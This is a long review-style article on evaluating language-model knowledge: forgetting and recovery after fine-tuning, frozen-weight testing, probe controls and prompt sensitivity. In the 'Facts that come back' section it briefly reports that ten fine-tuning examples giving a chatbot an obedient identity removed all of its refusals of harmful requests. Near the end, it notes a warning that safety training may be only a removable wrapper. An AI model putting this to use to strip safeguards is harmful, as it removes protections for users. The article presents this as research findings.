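| Web Questions | 9.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| English to German | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| English to Romanian | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| XSum (summaries) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| WikiLingua (summaries) | 4.6 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

Standard fine-tuning eliminated six of the eight abilities, and the two that remained require the same kind of answer as RTE. The average score fell only from 17.5 to 15.4 because a large gain on CB offset most of the loss. ProMoT preserved question answering and summarization, and its accuracy on RTE was slightly higher than that of standard fine-tuning (92.8% against 92.1%). When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the weights together instead of in two stages, the TriviaQA score fell to 0.8 and the translation and summarization scores fell to zero. Placing a worked example in ordinary words before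 every training input did not prevent the loss either.

However, the soft prompt probably captures more than the format. Training only the soft prompt, with the model frozen, already gave a score of 91.3% on RTE, so the prompt captured nearly the whole task. That left little error for the second stage to correct, so ProMoT may protect other abilities for much the same reason that linear probing followed by fine-tuning does.

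This can't be the whole explanation, because in another experiment the second stage taught the model something. After ProMoT training on English-to-French translation, mT5's score for German rose from 4.0 to 15.5 and its score for Romanian rose from 1.8 to 18.5, with the soft prompt removed. Standard fine-tuning on the same data left both scores below 1. However, ProMoT still lowered one of the two summary scores from 6.4 to 1.5.

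### Where the effect is weaker

mT5 was not good at most of these tasks to begin with, so its abilities may have been unusually easy to lose. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned PaLM 8B, a stronger model that only predicts the next token, on French translation. Its TriviaQA score fell from 44.7 to 37.1, a modest loss, while its score for translation into German fell from 23.9 to 3.8. The damage was greatest where the new task differed from the old one mainly in the language of the output.

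Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning narrowed what the model could do for some combinations of tasks, and did so much less for others. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on one of five tasks at a time and tested it on the rest. Models trained on classification scored almost zero when they had to write summaries or questions, and mostly wrote class labels instead. Models trained to write text could generally still classify, and training on summaries even improved accuracy on MNLI.

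Some of this asymmetry may come from the scoring. For classification, Yang and colleagues took the permitted label to which the model gave the highest probability, so a model could not fail by answering in the wrong form. A summariser that would have responded to an MNLI pair with a sentence still got a normal accuracy score. For summaries and questions, the model had to write the answer itself. Anyone measuring what a narrowed model can still do can therefore remove much of the format problem by scoring a fixed set of answers.

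The wording of the prompt also mattered. All the prompts in the first round began with the same "###" marker, which may have led the model to treat every input as its training task. With more distinct prompts, a model trained to classify Amazon reviews wrote summaries again, so the training had evidently not destroyed that ability. It still failed to write questions.

Yang and colleagues also had some success on writing tasks by putting worked examples before the training inputs. Models trained this way did better than ordinary fine-tuned models on new datasets and other tasks, and their weights changed less (about 20% less on the summary task). When the training task was classification, the examples helped the model keep its ability to write text but made it worse at the classification task itself.

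### Erased or no longer used

The Amazon model recovered an ability after the prompt changed. A model may also retain an ability that no prompt brings back, and researchers have three main ways to test for this.

One way to check what a fine-tuned model still computes is to inspect the network. If a linear probe can recover the right answer from the features, the model still computes the relevant information. But a probe may pick up information that the model never uses, so a positive result is weaker evidence than a correct answer from the model.

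Another is to undo part of the training by removing a soft prompt, a few neurons or one component of the weight change. If the old ability returns while most of the fine-tuning stays in place, the fine-tuning was blocking it. The amount removed matters because taking away the entire change would restore the original model and prove nothing.

Researchers can also retrain the model on the old task and see how fast it recovers. This test needs a control, because any model can learn a task from enough data. The control can be a model that never had the ability, or test items containing facts that the retraining could not have taught.

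In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) used all three on networks small enough to study in detail. In their main experiment, a network learned to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b's in strings that always had one more b than a. The network could get every training example right by counting the a's and adding one. This is a shortcut like word overlap in MNLI, and it fails on strings where the two counts are unrelated.

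After this training, the network counted a's badly, but removing just 5 to 15 neurons largely restored the skill and made the network worse at its new task. Linear probes also found the count of a's in the intermediate layers. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had added a small "wrapper" to the old ability and left that ability almost unchanged.

The evidence was clearest when the learning rate was a hundredth of the one in pretraining. When it was a tenth, probes found less of the old ability in networks that had relied on the shortcut. In retraining, networks that had practised counting b's in pretraining relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps, but those that had hardly practised it needed about 3,000. A control that had first learned to count b's reached perfect accuracy after about 4,500 steps, and only with the higher learning rate. The old ability had left a trace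 in every case, but sometimes it gave only a fairly small advantage.

They found a similar pattern in small models that write children's stories. The models had learned to include plot twists, and fine-tuning then trained them not to. One of these models and a control that had never seen twists in pretraining both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on twists, the first model included them in 56% of stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, so an evaluator who tested the models only then could not have told a suppressed ability from one the model never had.

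### Facts that come back

Particular facts allow a cleaner test, because training a model on some facts can't teach it others. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, then on questions about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the last stage.

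To check whether the model still had the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they did this 150 steps into training on the new people, and to 96% when they did it at the end. The model couldn't have learned the tested half from the retraining, so it must have kept nearly all those facts while failing to produce them. Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting".

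The old and new questions had the same form, so format specialisation in Wang and colleagues' sense does not explain this result. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", their term for the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a task. They found that the early steps of new training undo this alignment, especially in the lower layers. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%.

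They saw something similar in a full-sized chatbot, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Ten training examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies, because refusing is a simple behaviour that a model might learn afresh from ten examples. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) supports the general idea with tests on several language models. It attributes most forgetting to the model activating the wrong internal function for an input, and reports that training seldom overwrites the old functions.

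Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a mechanism for how facts can become inaccessible. In a simplified model of memory, each fact has a key (what the question is about) and a value (the answer). All keys share a common component, whose strength is $\alpha$. When the model trains on new facts, the internal state $h_a$ of an old fact $a$ changes approximately as

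$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta},$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error gradient of the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on which old fact it is, so all the old facts move together. They stay as distinct from one another as before, but the shift favours the answers of the new facts, and the model gives those instead. If the new answers come from the whole vocabulary, the errors largely cancel and there is no sudden collapse. Slower changes specific to each fact also build up, and these do permanent damage.

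The shift can reverse without any practice on the old facts. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the shared shift starts to interfere with them, and further training reverses it. Palit and colleagues saw recall of the old facts collapse and then recover in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, when they taught it facts about invented people with random employers and home towns. When they taught it which companies made various real products, recall of the old facts did not recover. They attribute this to the fact that a product gives a clue to its maker (a car suggests a carmaker), so the shared shift remains useful.

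They then edited the weights to test the mechanism. The change that training made to each weight matrix can be split into singular components, ordered by size. Removing only the largest component from each matrix restored most of the old facts in both cases, whereas removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also removed some of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on the new ones, so the edit did more than undo some of the training. This is strong evidence that the old facts were hidden, though it comes from only one fairly small pretrained model.

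### How long a hidden ability lasts

If training continues, a hidden ability can disappear for good. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, used an artificial grammar to measure how long this takes. They pretrained a model on the full grammar and then fine-tuned it on text that used only half the rules. The model soon stopped using the other half in its output. But its features still represented the dropped rules as equivalent to the ones it kept, and it could still use the dropped rules to understand a context and predict what came next. These abilities broke down only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

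The two kinds of loss depended on the learning rate $\eta$ in different ways. With Adam, the optimiser they used, each step has a size of about $\eta$. A steady push in one direction moves the weights by about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps, while random pushes partly cancel and move them by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. To move the weights by a given distance $D$ therefore takes

$$t_{\text{steady}} \propto \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \propto \frac{D^2}{\eta^2}.$$

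The output changed at a rate proportional to the learning rate, and the features were lost at a rate proportional to its square. So the training data drive the change in behaviour, while accumulated noise degrades the underlying knowledge. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the behaviour changes ten times more slowly, but the knowledge decays a hundred times more slowly.

The pattern was similar in a small model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps. If French text was added back to the training data at that stage, the model recovered its French at once. After about 100 steps, its features for French began to deteriorate, and relearning became much slower. Luo and colleagues also trained two larger models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to prefer particular ways of formatting code, but found the two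 timescales only in some cases.

Fine-tuning can cause a large loss of ability that is mostly recoverable. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on medical exam questions, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. Without further training, they then kept only the largest singular components of the weight change and discarded the rest as noise. This recovered about 88% of the lost GSM8K points, which puts the score near 82%. In one layer of another model, the edit kept only 30 of 3,072 components. Across all their experiments, the edited models kept 97% of their accuracy on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for.

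Such a collapse was not typical. Of 126 combinations of model, training task and benchmark, fine-tuning lowered the score by at least three points in 30 and raised it by at least three in 55. The recovery is less direct evidence of hidden knowledge than retraining on half the facts, because the edit moves most of the weights back towards their original values. It does show that one set of weights can hold both the medical training and the mathematics. Averaging the old and new weights repaired the mathematics score slightly better than the edit did.

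It is unclear how this fits with the work on OLMo. Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the largest component of the weight change, while Abro and Tahir restored abilities by keeping the largest components and removing the small ones. Perhaps memorised facts are lost mainly because of one shared shift, and long chains of reasoning fail mainly because of many small errors. Nobody has yet tested both edits on the same losses.

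### When a wrong answer is not ignorance

The simplest precaution for an evaluator is to read what the model wrote. If it answered a trivia question with "True", its score of zero is almost no evidence of how much trivia it knows. An average over many benchmarks can also mislead, because it can stay nearly level while several abilities disappear.

A wrong answer in the right form is harder to interpret, because the model may still know the fact. In the biography experiment, the model scored 10% but knew nearly everything. Retraining on separate examples can reveal such knowledge. If the model then fully recovers facts outside the retraining data, it had almost certainly kept them. This also matters for safety. Jain and colleagues warn that if safety training only adds a wrapper, further fine-tuning on an unrelated task could accidentally remove it.

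If retraining does not bring the answer back, the evaluator still can't conclude that pretraining never taught it. The retraining may have been too brief, or the model may have learned the fact in pretraining and lost it during a long fine-tuning run. In the second case, the fine-tuned model no longer knows the fact, but that is not evidence about what the original model knew. To find that out, the evaluator would have to test a copy from before the fine-tuning.

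## The case for measuring knowledge with the weights frozen

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by not training the model at all. Fine-tuning can give a model correct answers that it did not have before and take away others that it did have, so

$$\text{correct after} = \text{correct before} - \text{lost} + \text{gained}.$$

A model's score after fine-tuning combines what it knew before with what it gained and lost in training, and many combinations could produce the same score. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so if a prompted model answers correctly, and neither the prompt nor luck explains the answer, the model must already have had the knowledge.

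### GPT-3 and MMLU

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with its weights frozen partly for practical reasons. Fine-tuning usually takes thousands of labelled examples for each new task, and these are hard to collect for many tasks, such as criticising a short story. They also thought that fine-tuned scores could be misleading. A model is more likely to learn accidental patterns if it is very flexible and its training data are narrow. Developers usually create both conditions by building a model large enough to absorb the web, then fine-tuning it on one narrow dataset. A model that matches people on a benchmark may therefore be worse than people at the underlying task.

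People seldom need thousands of examples to learn a task. Crowd workers often start from a description and one demonstration, so Brown and colleagues thought that a one-shot prompt, or sometimes a zero-shot prompt, gave the fairest comparison with human performance. They conceded that zero-shot tests can be "unfairly hard", because someone asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" may know the records without knowing what the table should contain.

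They did not expect frozen models to get the best scores, and most of GPT-3's few-shot results were below those of the best fine-tuned models. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more, which was as good as any fine-tuned model answering from memory. They also did not think that prompting rules out shortcuts. A zero-shot prompt avoids accidental patterns only if they are not widespread in the pretraining text, and the giveaway words in MNLI show that a frozen model can use such patterns too.

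*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark designed to test models with their weights frozen. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. It has no large training set. Each subject has five solved questions for the prompt, and nearly all the rest are for testing.

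Hendrycks and colleagues favored testing models with their weights frozen mainly because people learn a subject mostly by reading and listening, and only a little from practice tests. American law fills a 164-volume encyclopedia, while fewer than 5,000 questions from the multistate bar exam are available. A model could hardly learn the law from those questions alone, so a law test should measure what it learned from reading. They also expected frozen weights to reduce shortcuts, because the model learns from ordinary text and is then tested on questions in another form.

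"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" also tested fine-tuning, using RoBERTa, a small model. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 extra law questions, RoBERTa scored only 32.8% on professional law, where guessing would give 25%. Training it on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases before fine-tuning raised the score to only 36.1%.

One MMLU result is a problem for the frozen approach. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on the whole benchmark with five examples in the prompt. UnifiedQA, a model with less than a tenth as many parameters, scored 48.9% with no examples from MMLU, but its developers had fine-tuned it on other question-answering datasets. That training may have taught UnifiedQA new facts. It may also have taught it how to handle multiple-choice questions, so that it could use facts it already had. If the second explanation is right, GPT-3 probably also knew more than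 its frozen score suggested.

### Prompting as a lower bound

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi et al., 2020) makes the usual argument that it is hard to tell whether a fine-tuned model learned something during pretraining or fine-tuning. It calls prompting "non-invasive" because prompting adds few or no parameters and doesn't require inspecting the network, and it concludes that prompting gives a lower bound on what the model knows. Prompting can miss facts the model has if the prompt is badly worded, but it can't add facts to the weights.

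The bound needs a correction for guessing. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance $c$ of being right, its accuracy is

$$a = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

Correcting for random guessing lowers GPT-3's score on four-option questions from 43.9% to about 25%. This is a rough estimate because the correction assumes the model guesses evenly among the options, when it may rule one out or favor the letter A.

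When the weights are frozen, a high score is therefore good evidence of knowledge. The test errs mainly by missing things the model knows, so a low score is only weak evidence of ignorance. After fine-tuning, a score can overstate or understate what the original model knew, and the evaluator can't easily tell which.

Shin and colleagues also showed how loose the bound can be. Their program adds a few "trigger" words to every input and repeatedly revises them. At each step, it uses gradients to find replacements that would make the correct labels more likely on a batch of training examples, tries the most promising ones, and keeps the best. The resulting prompts rarely make sense to a person. For film reviews, the best prompt for RoBERTa followed each review with "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and a blank. The table gives two models' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative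 ones.

| Method | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 63.2 | 85.2 |
| Searched prompt | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Linear probe | 83.4 | 88.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.5 | 96.7 |

BERT seemed barely able to do the task with the hand-written prompt, but the same weights scored 19 points higher with a different one.

However, the program used labelled reviews to search for those words, so it did learn a little from the training data. Six words from a vocabulary of about 50,000 can carry at most 94 bits, and the words that stand for "positive" and "negative" can carry about another 156. That is far too little to store the answers to thousands of reviews, though it could be enough to steer the model towards a shortcut. For factual questions, a searched prompt could also favour whichever answers were common in the training set. A plain prompt written in advance gives a lower score,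 but one that is easier to interpret.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

The same doubt about training applies to probes on frozen features, because a probe has its own trained weights. If the features record exactly which words are in a sentence, a powerful enough probe could learn grammar from its training labels, and its success would reveal very little about the model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check for this. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using features from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on those. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its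 label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

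All three probes did equally well on the real labels. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units also learned nearly all the random ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. It could have reached much the same score by memorising facts about individual words, such as that "walk" is usually a verb, an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, this kind of probe did slightly better with random targets (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

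The control can also change a conclusion about the model. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy on real labels than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second layer had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer may have been more accurate only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

Later work found flaws in the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control is too unlike language because it gives each word a fixed label, whereas the same word can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the features came from an untrained network. The score on random labels therefore depends on the features as well as the probe, and subtracting it does not isolate what the probe learned by itself.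 *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels with the help of the features. A probe that needs many examples does badly on this measure even if it eventually becomes accurate. Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, presents them as one.

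Prompting sometimes reveals more of what a model knows than probing does. Shin and colleagues tested RoBERTa on a three-way inference task with equal numbers of each label, and it scored 69.3% with a prompt found by search and 49.4% with a linear probe.

### Moscow and Baku

Fine-tuning can spoil a measurement of factual knowledge even when all the training facts are true. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023) gave T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, the prompt "Marat Makhmutov was born in", and it correctly filled the blank with "Moscow". They then fine-tuned it on questions of the same form about other people, where the answer to five of them was Moscow and the answer to another five was Baku. The fine-tuned model filled the original blank with "Baku".

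Kazemi and colleagues attribute this to what they call frequency shock. Moscow appears far more often than Baku in ordinary text, and the pretrained model's predictions reflect this. The two cities were equally common in the fine-tuning set. The model adjusted to those frequencies and began to name rare places too often and common ones not often enough.

A simplified calculation shows how this can reverse an answer. Suppose the model combines how common a city is with how well the name fits it:

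$$P(\text{city}\mid\text{name}) \propto P(\text{city})\,P(\text{name}\mid\text{city}).$$

In LAMA, a standard set of factual questions, Moscow is the answer 13 times and Baku 4 times. Suppose that, before training, the model gives Moscow a 70% chance and Baku 30% for some name. If training gives the two cities equal prior probability, it divides the odds in favour of Moscow by 13/4. Baku then becomes the more likely answer, at 58%, even though the model's information about the name hasn't changed.

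Kazemi and colleagues name two other effects. Range shift is an extreme form of frequency shock, in which the model mostly gives answers it saw in training. Task learning is the useful effect, because the model learns what kind of answer the question requires. To compare these effects, they made three training sets whose answers differed from the test answers to a small, medium or large degree. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model's top answer was right, averaged over types of fact.

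| Answers in the training set | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as frequent as in the test | 35.2 | 47.0 | 51.9 |
| Mostly the same answers, but all equally frequent | 35.2 | 42.8 | 43.6 |
| None in common with the test | 19.5 | 27.0 | 18.0 |

The first two rows use the same test questions, but changing the training set lowered the fine-tuned score by eight points. Part of the 51.9% must therefore come from matching answer frequencies. In the last row, fine-tuning made the model worse than it was with no examples.

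The results for birthplaces fit the sum at the start of this section. Of 944 test questions, the model answered 115 correctly before training and 122 after training on equally frequent answers. The total changed little, but the model lost 58 of its original correct answers and gained 65 others. Just over half of the lost answers were London, Paris, Berlin, Barcelona, Vienna or Brooklyn, which are all common in ordinary text. When the training and test answers did not overlap, the model kept three of its 63 original correct answers. For 59 of the 60 it lost, it gave a place from the training set instead.

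The gains also show a weakness of zero-shot tests. After training on answers with realistic frequencies, the model corrected 115 birthplaces that it had previously got wrong. For 90 of them, it had named the right country, but the test required the city. It may have known many of these cities all along, although it could sometimes have guessed a large city in the right country.

Averaging the scores that the fine-tuned and few-shot models gave each answer achieved 53.5% and 46.9% on the first two datasets, better than either model alone. Always choosing the better model for each question would achieve 59.3% and 52.9%. Each method therefore finds facts that the other misses, so neither score fully measures what the model knows.

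### Asking with examples alone

A prompt in ordinary words tests both whether the model understands the question and whether it knows the answer. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, removed the question. To test whether a model knows Einstein's birth year, they might write "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and let the model continue. Only the pattern in the examples indicates that a birth year should come next.

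This also keeps hints out of the wording. In earlier work, the prompt "x is elected y" got better results than "x has the position of y" on questions about people's jobs. But the word "elected" rules out professors and favours presidents, so some of the improvement may have come from that hint.

The method needs more examples than an ordinary few-shot prompt because they have to convey the question as well as the form of the answer. Given only Einstein's name and birth year, followed by the name of the physicist Peter Grünberg, Llama-2-7B answered 2007. With four examples, it gave the correct birth year, 1939. Wu and colleagues settled on 50 examples. They found that including invented people did little harm, but wrong dates for real people made the model much less likely to produce correct dates for the others.

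The experimenters compared the method with hand-written prompts on 12 types of fact and four models. When the models wrote their own answers, they got 45% of the facts right with hand-written prompts and 61% with the method. When the experimenters instead compared the probabilities of 100 possible answers, the results were 71% and 78%. Fixing the possible answers helped the hand-written prompts more than removing the question did, which suggests that much of their shortfall was due to format. All four percentages come from the same frozen models, so the lower ones were underestimates of what the models knew.

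A single prompt format tests one way of knowing something, and a model may have others. Wu and colleagues point out that a model that continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" has connected Germany to Berlin in the same way as France to Paris, but need not know that the word for this is "capital". Conversely, a model that correctly completes "The capital of Germany is" may not recognize the parallel with France. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar problem with arithmetic, where GPT-3 could expand the acronym for the order of operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

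### The briefing that people get

Psychologists tell people what to do before testing them. Lampinen (2024) argues in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* that comparisons between people and language models have often ignored this. In the research Lampinen re-examined, the models had to complete sentences such as "The doctors that the bicyclist by the trees", where the next verb should be "visits", not "visit". Such sentences are hard because the verb's subject is singular and the other two nouns are plural. Earlier models did worse than chance on them, while people did better.

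But the people had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback on every answer, while the models had received only the beginning of a sentence. Lampinen put two or eight correct sentences before each test item, using different nouns, verbs and prepositions from those in the item. With two examples, both simpler than the test sentences, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla made fewer errors than people in every condition. With eight, it erred less than 10% of the time in every condition. A version with a tenth as many parameters also beat the human results.

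The human data looked less impressive on a second reading, because people did about as well as chance when they first met the hardest sentences after their practice session. The two tests differed, since the people looked for errors in Italian sentences and the models chose verbs in English ones. Even so, the original conclusion that people can process such sentences and these models can't depended on giving only the people preparation.

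Lampinen explains that a language model learns from all kinds of text, including careless forum comments and jokes about bad grammar, so a bare sentence does not indicate that the model should continue it correctly. He compares a zero-shot test to shouting a question at a stranger in the street, who may well know the answer but not give it.

To check whether eight sentences could teach the model the grammar, Lampinen tested a prompt of eight sentences without any nesting. Chinchilla still did much better than people on the hardest items, so the prompt can't have worked mainly by demonstrating nested structure, though examples may contribute more in other tasks.

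### Choosing the prompt without a large labelled set

Results depend on the wording of the prompt, so researchers may try several prompts and report the best result. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) points out that this can use hundreds of uncounted labelled examples. Brown and colleagues varied the phrasing of GPT-3's prompts and the number of examples to improve its accuracy on validation questions. CLIP's developers tuned its "zero-shot" prompts on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images, which raised accuracy by about five points.

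Perez and colleagues asked how well someone could choose a prompt using only the examples that go into it, which they call "true few-shot" learning. They tested nine GPT models on 41 types of fact, with five examples and about 12 candidate prompts for each type. To rate a prompt, they held out one example, put the other four in the prompt, and measured the probability the model assigned to the held-out answer. They repeated this for each example and chose the prompt with the best average. They also tried rating prompts by predicting each example from only those before it.

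The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, closing only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For most model sizes, a chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time and had roughly a one-in-four chance of losing about 13 points. Choosing a prompt was no easier for the largest GPT-3. Holding out one example at a time identified its best prompt in 21% of cases, compared with 9% for a random choice. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly help.

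These results weaken the claim that a frozen model needs only five examples when hundreds were used to choose the prompt. A fair comparison would let the fine-tuned model train on those labelled examples too. Tuning the prompt is less of a problem for measuring what the model knows, because choosing one of 16 prompts conveys at most four bits of information about the labels, much too little to supply the facts. But it can favour a prompt that gives hints, like the one with "elected".

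Choosing the best prompt by its score on the test questions causes a different error. Suppose 12 prompts each have a true accuracy of 50% and are each scored on 120 questions. Each score will typically be off by about 4.6 points. If these errors are independent, the highest score will be about 57% on average, even though no prompt is better than the others, so it can no longer serve as a lower bound. This overestimate is smaller if all the prompts share the same questions.

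Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers report every prompt they considered and how they chose among them, count all validation examples as examples used, and ideally run the final test only once. Evaluators measuring knowledge should also fix several prompts in advance, use more than one answer format, and report the spread of scores along with the average. A high score on one format and a low score on another suggests that the model has the knowledge but struggles with the second format.

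The choice of format can decide which model looks best. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six small Norwegian models that differed only in their training text, using two reasonable ways of testing them. Both used five examples and took the best result from several prompts. In one, the experimenters compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer, without showing it the alternatives. In the other, the model saw a list of options and chose a letter. The scoring rules also differed. The model that came first in one ranking came last in the other, and 12 of the 15 pairs of models switched order (Kendall's $\tau$ = −0.6).

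Qian and colleagues looked for methods whose scores rise as training continues, are clearly above chance, and rank models consistently. Across 26 small models and 80 tasks in four languages, using five examples and several prompts consistently helped. Small models gave clearer results when the experimenters scored the text of each answer, but lettered options became more competitive as model size increased. One likely reason is that a small model can identify the right answer before it can match it to its letter.

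### Frozen does not mean untouched

Freezing a model's weights for a test does not undo the fine-tuning that most public models have already had. UnifiedQA's result on MMLU was an early example of a fine-tuned model tested with frozen weights. Evaluators have to compare a fine-tuned model with its base model to find out what the fine-tuning changed.

When Wu and colleagues made this comparison with their lists of examples, the fine-tuned version got fewer facts right than its base model in 12 of 13 cases. Llama-2-70B fell from 84.6% to 73.9% and Gemma-7B from 74.9% to 51.1%, while one version of Mixtral rose from 83.2% to 83.5%. They conclude that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions reduces its knowledge, which goes further than their evidence. Bare lists of names and dates are ordinary in the web text used to train base models, but they look nothing like the conversations used to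 train chatbots, so the chatbots may have kept many of those facts but become worse at continuing lists.

With a different format, the base models can look far worse. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tests models on literary and linguistic analysis. Human markers gave DeepSeek V3 40.5% and its base version 2.7%. But the two versions also had different prompts and different length limits for their answers, so later training may not account for the whole gap. For instance, a base model may continue an essay question with more questions and get no marks, however much it knows about literature.

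Some evaluators now use the same format to test base models and their post-trained versions, which developers have trained further. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has every model continue plain text that begins with the same six worked examples, because base models can't use a chat layout. The post-trained models also take the test in their usual chat layout. The paper compares only their plain-text scores with the base models' scores, and the difference between their plain-text and chat scores shows how much the layout matters.

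The base models could follow this format, putting at least 99% of their probability on the two permitted answers, "yes" and "no". Further training improved the results in some conditions and hardly changed them in others. At 32 billion parameters, the post-trained model did worse than its base version. The large and opposite gaps in the other two comparisons may therefore be due in large part to their formats.

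Outsiders often can't make this comparison for commercial models, because many developers release only the finished version. Testing such a model with its weights frozen can still give a lower bound on what it knows, but it can't show whether the model learned a fact in pretraining or from the developer's later training.

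## The case for fine-tuning before measuring

A model may fail a frozen test because the prompt does not bring out an ability the model has, which is called under-elicitation. It may have the knowledge to answer a question but not reply with a letter as required, for example, or it may continue the list of questions instead of answering the last one. Two models with the same knowledge can then get very different scores because one was trained on far more multiple-choice questions. On this view a frozen test is not neutral, because developers have already prepared their models for it to different and usually unknown degrees. The proposed solution is to fine-tune every model on the same practice material before testing it.

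### How much the prompt can change a score

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. Across 30 symbols, the MMLU score varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?". Its average was 69.3%, so the question mark was unusually bad, but an evaluator who happened to use it would have badly underestimated the model. When the researchers also named the separator in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gained 14.2 points, so it had probably been misreading the layout.

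Earlier work reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found gaps of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Model size is a poor guide to which models are affected. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models with one to eight billion parameters on classifying film reviews. The gap between the best and worst prompt was 2.8 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 91.6 points for one with 7 billion.

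Larger commercial models are sensitive too. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows the average number of points each model lost from the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
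| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A single change altered the relative ranking of the models in 63% of cases. More reasoning does not necessarily help. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points in its thinking mode, the largest loss of any frontier system tested. However, typos damage the question itself, so these losses are weaker evidence that models misunderstand test formats, and evaluators can avoid them by checking their spelling.

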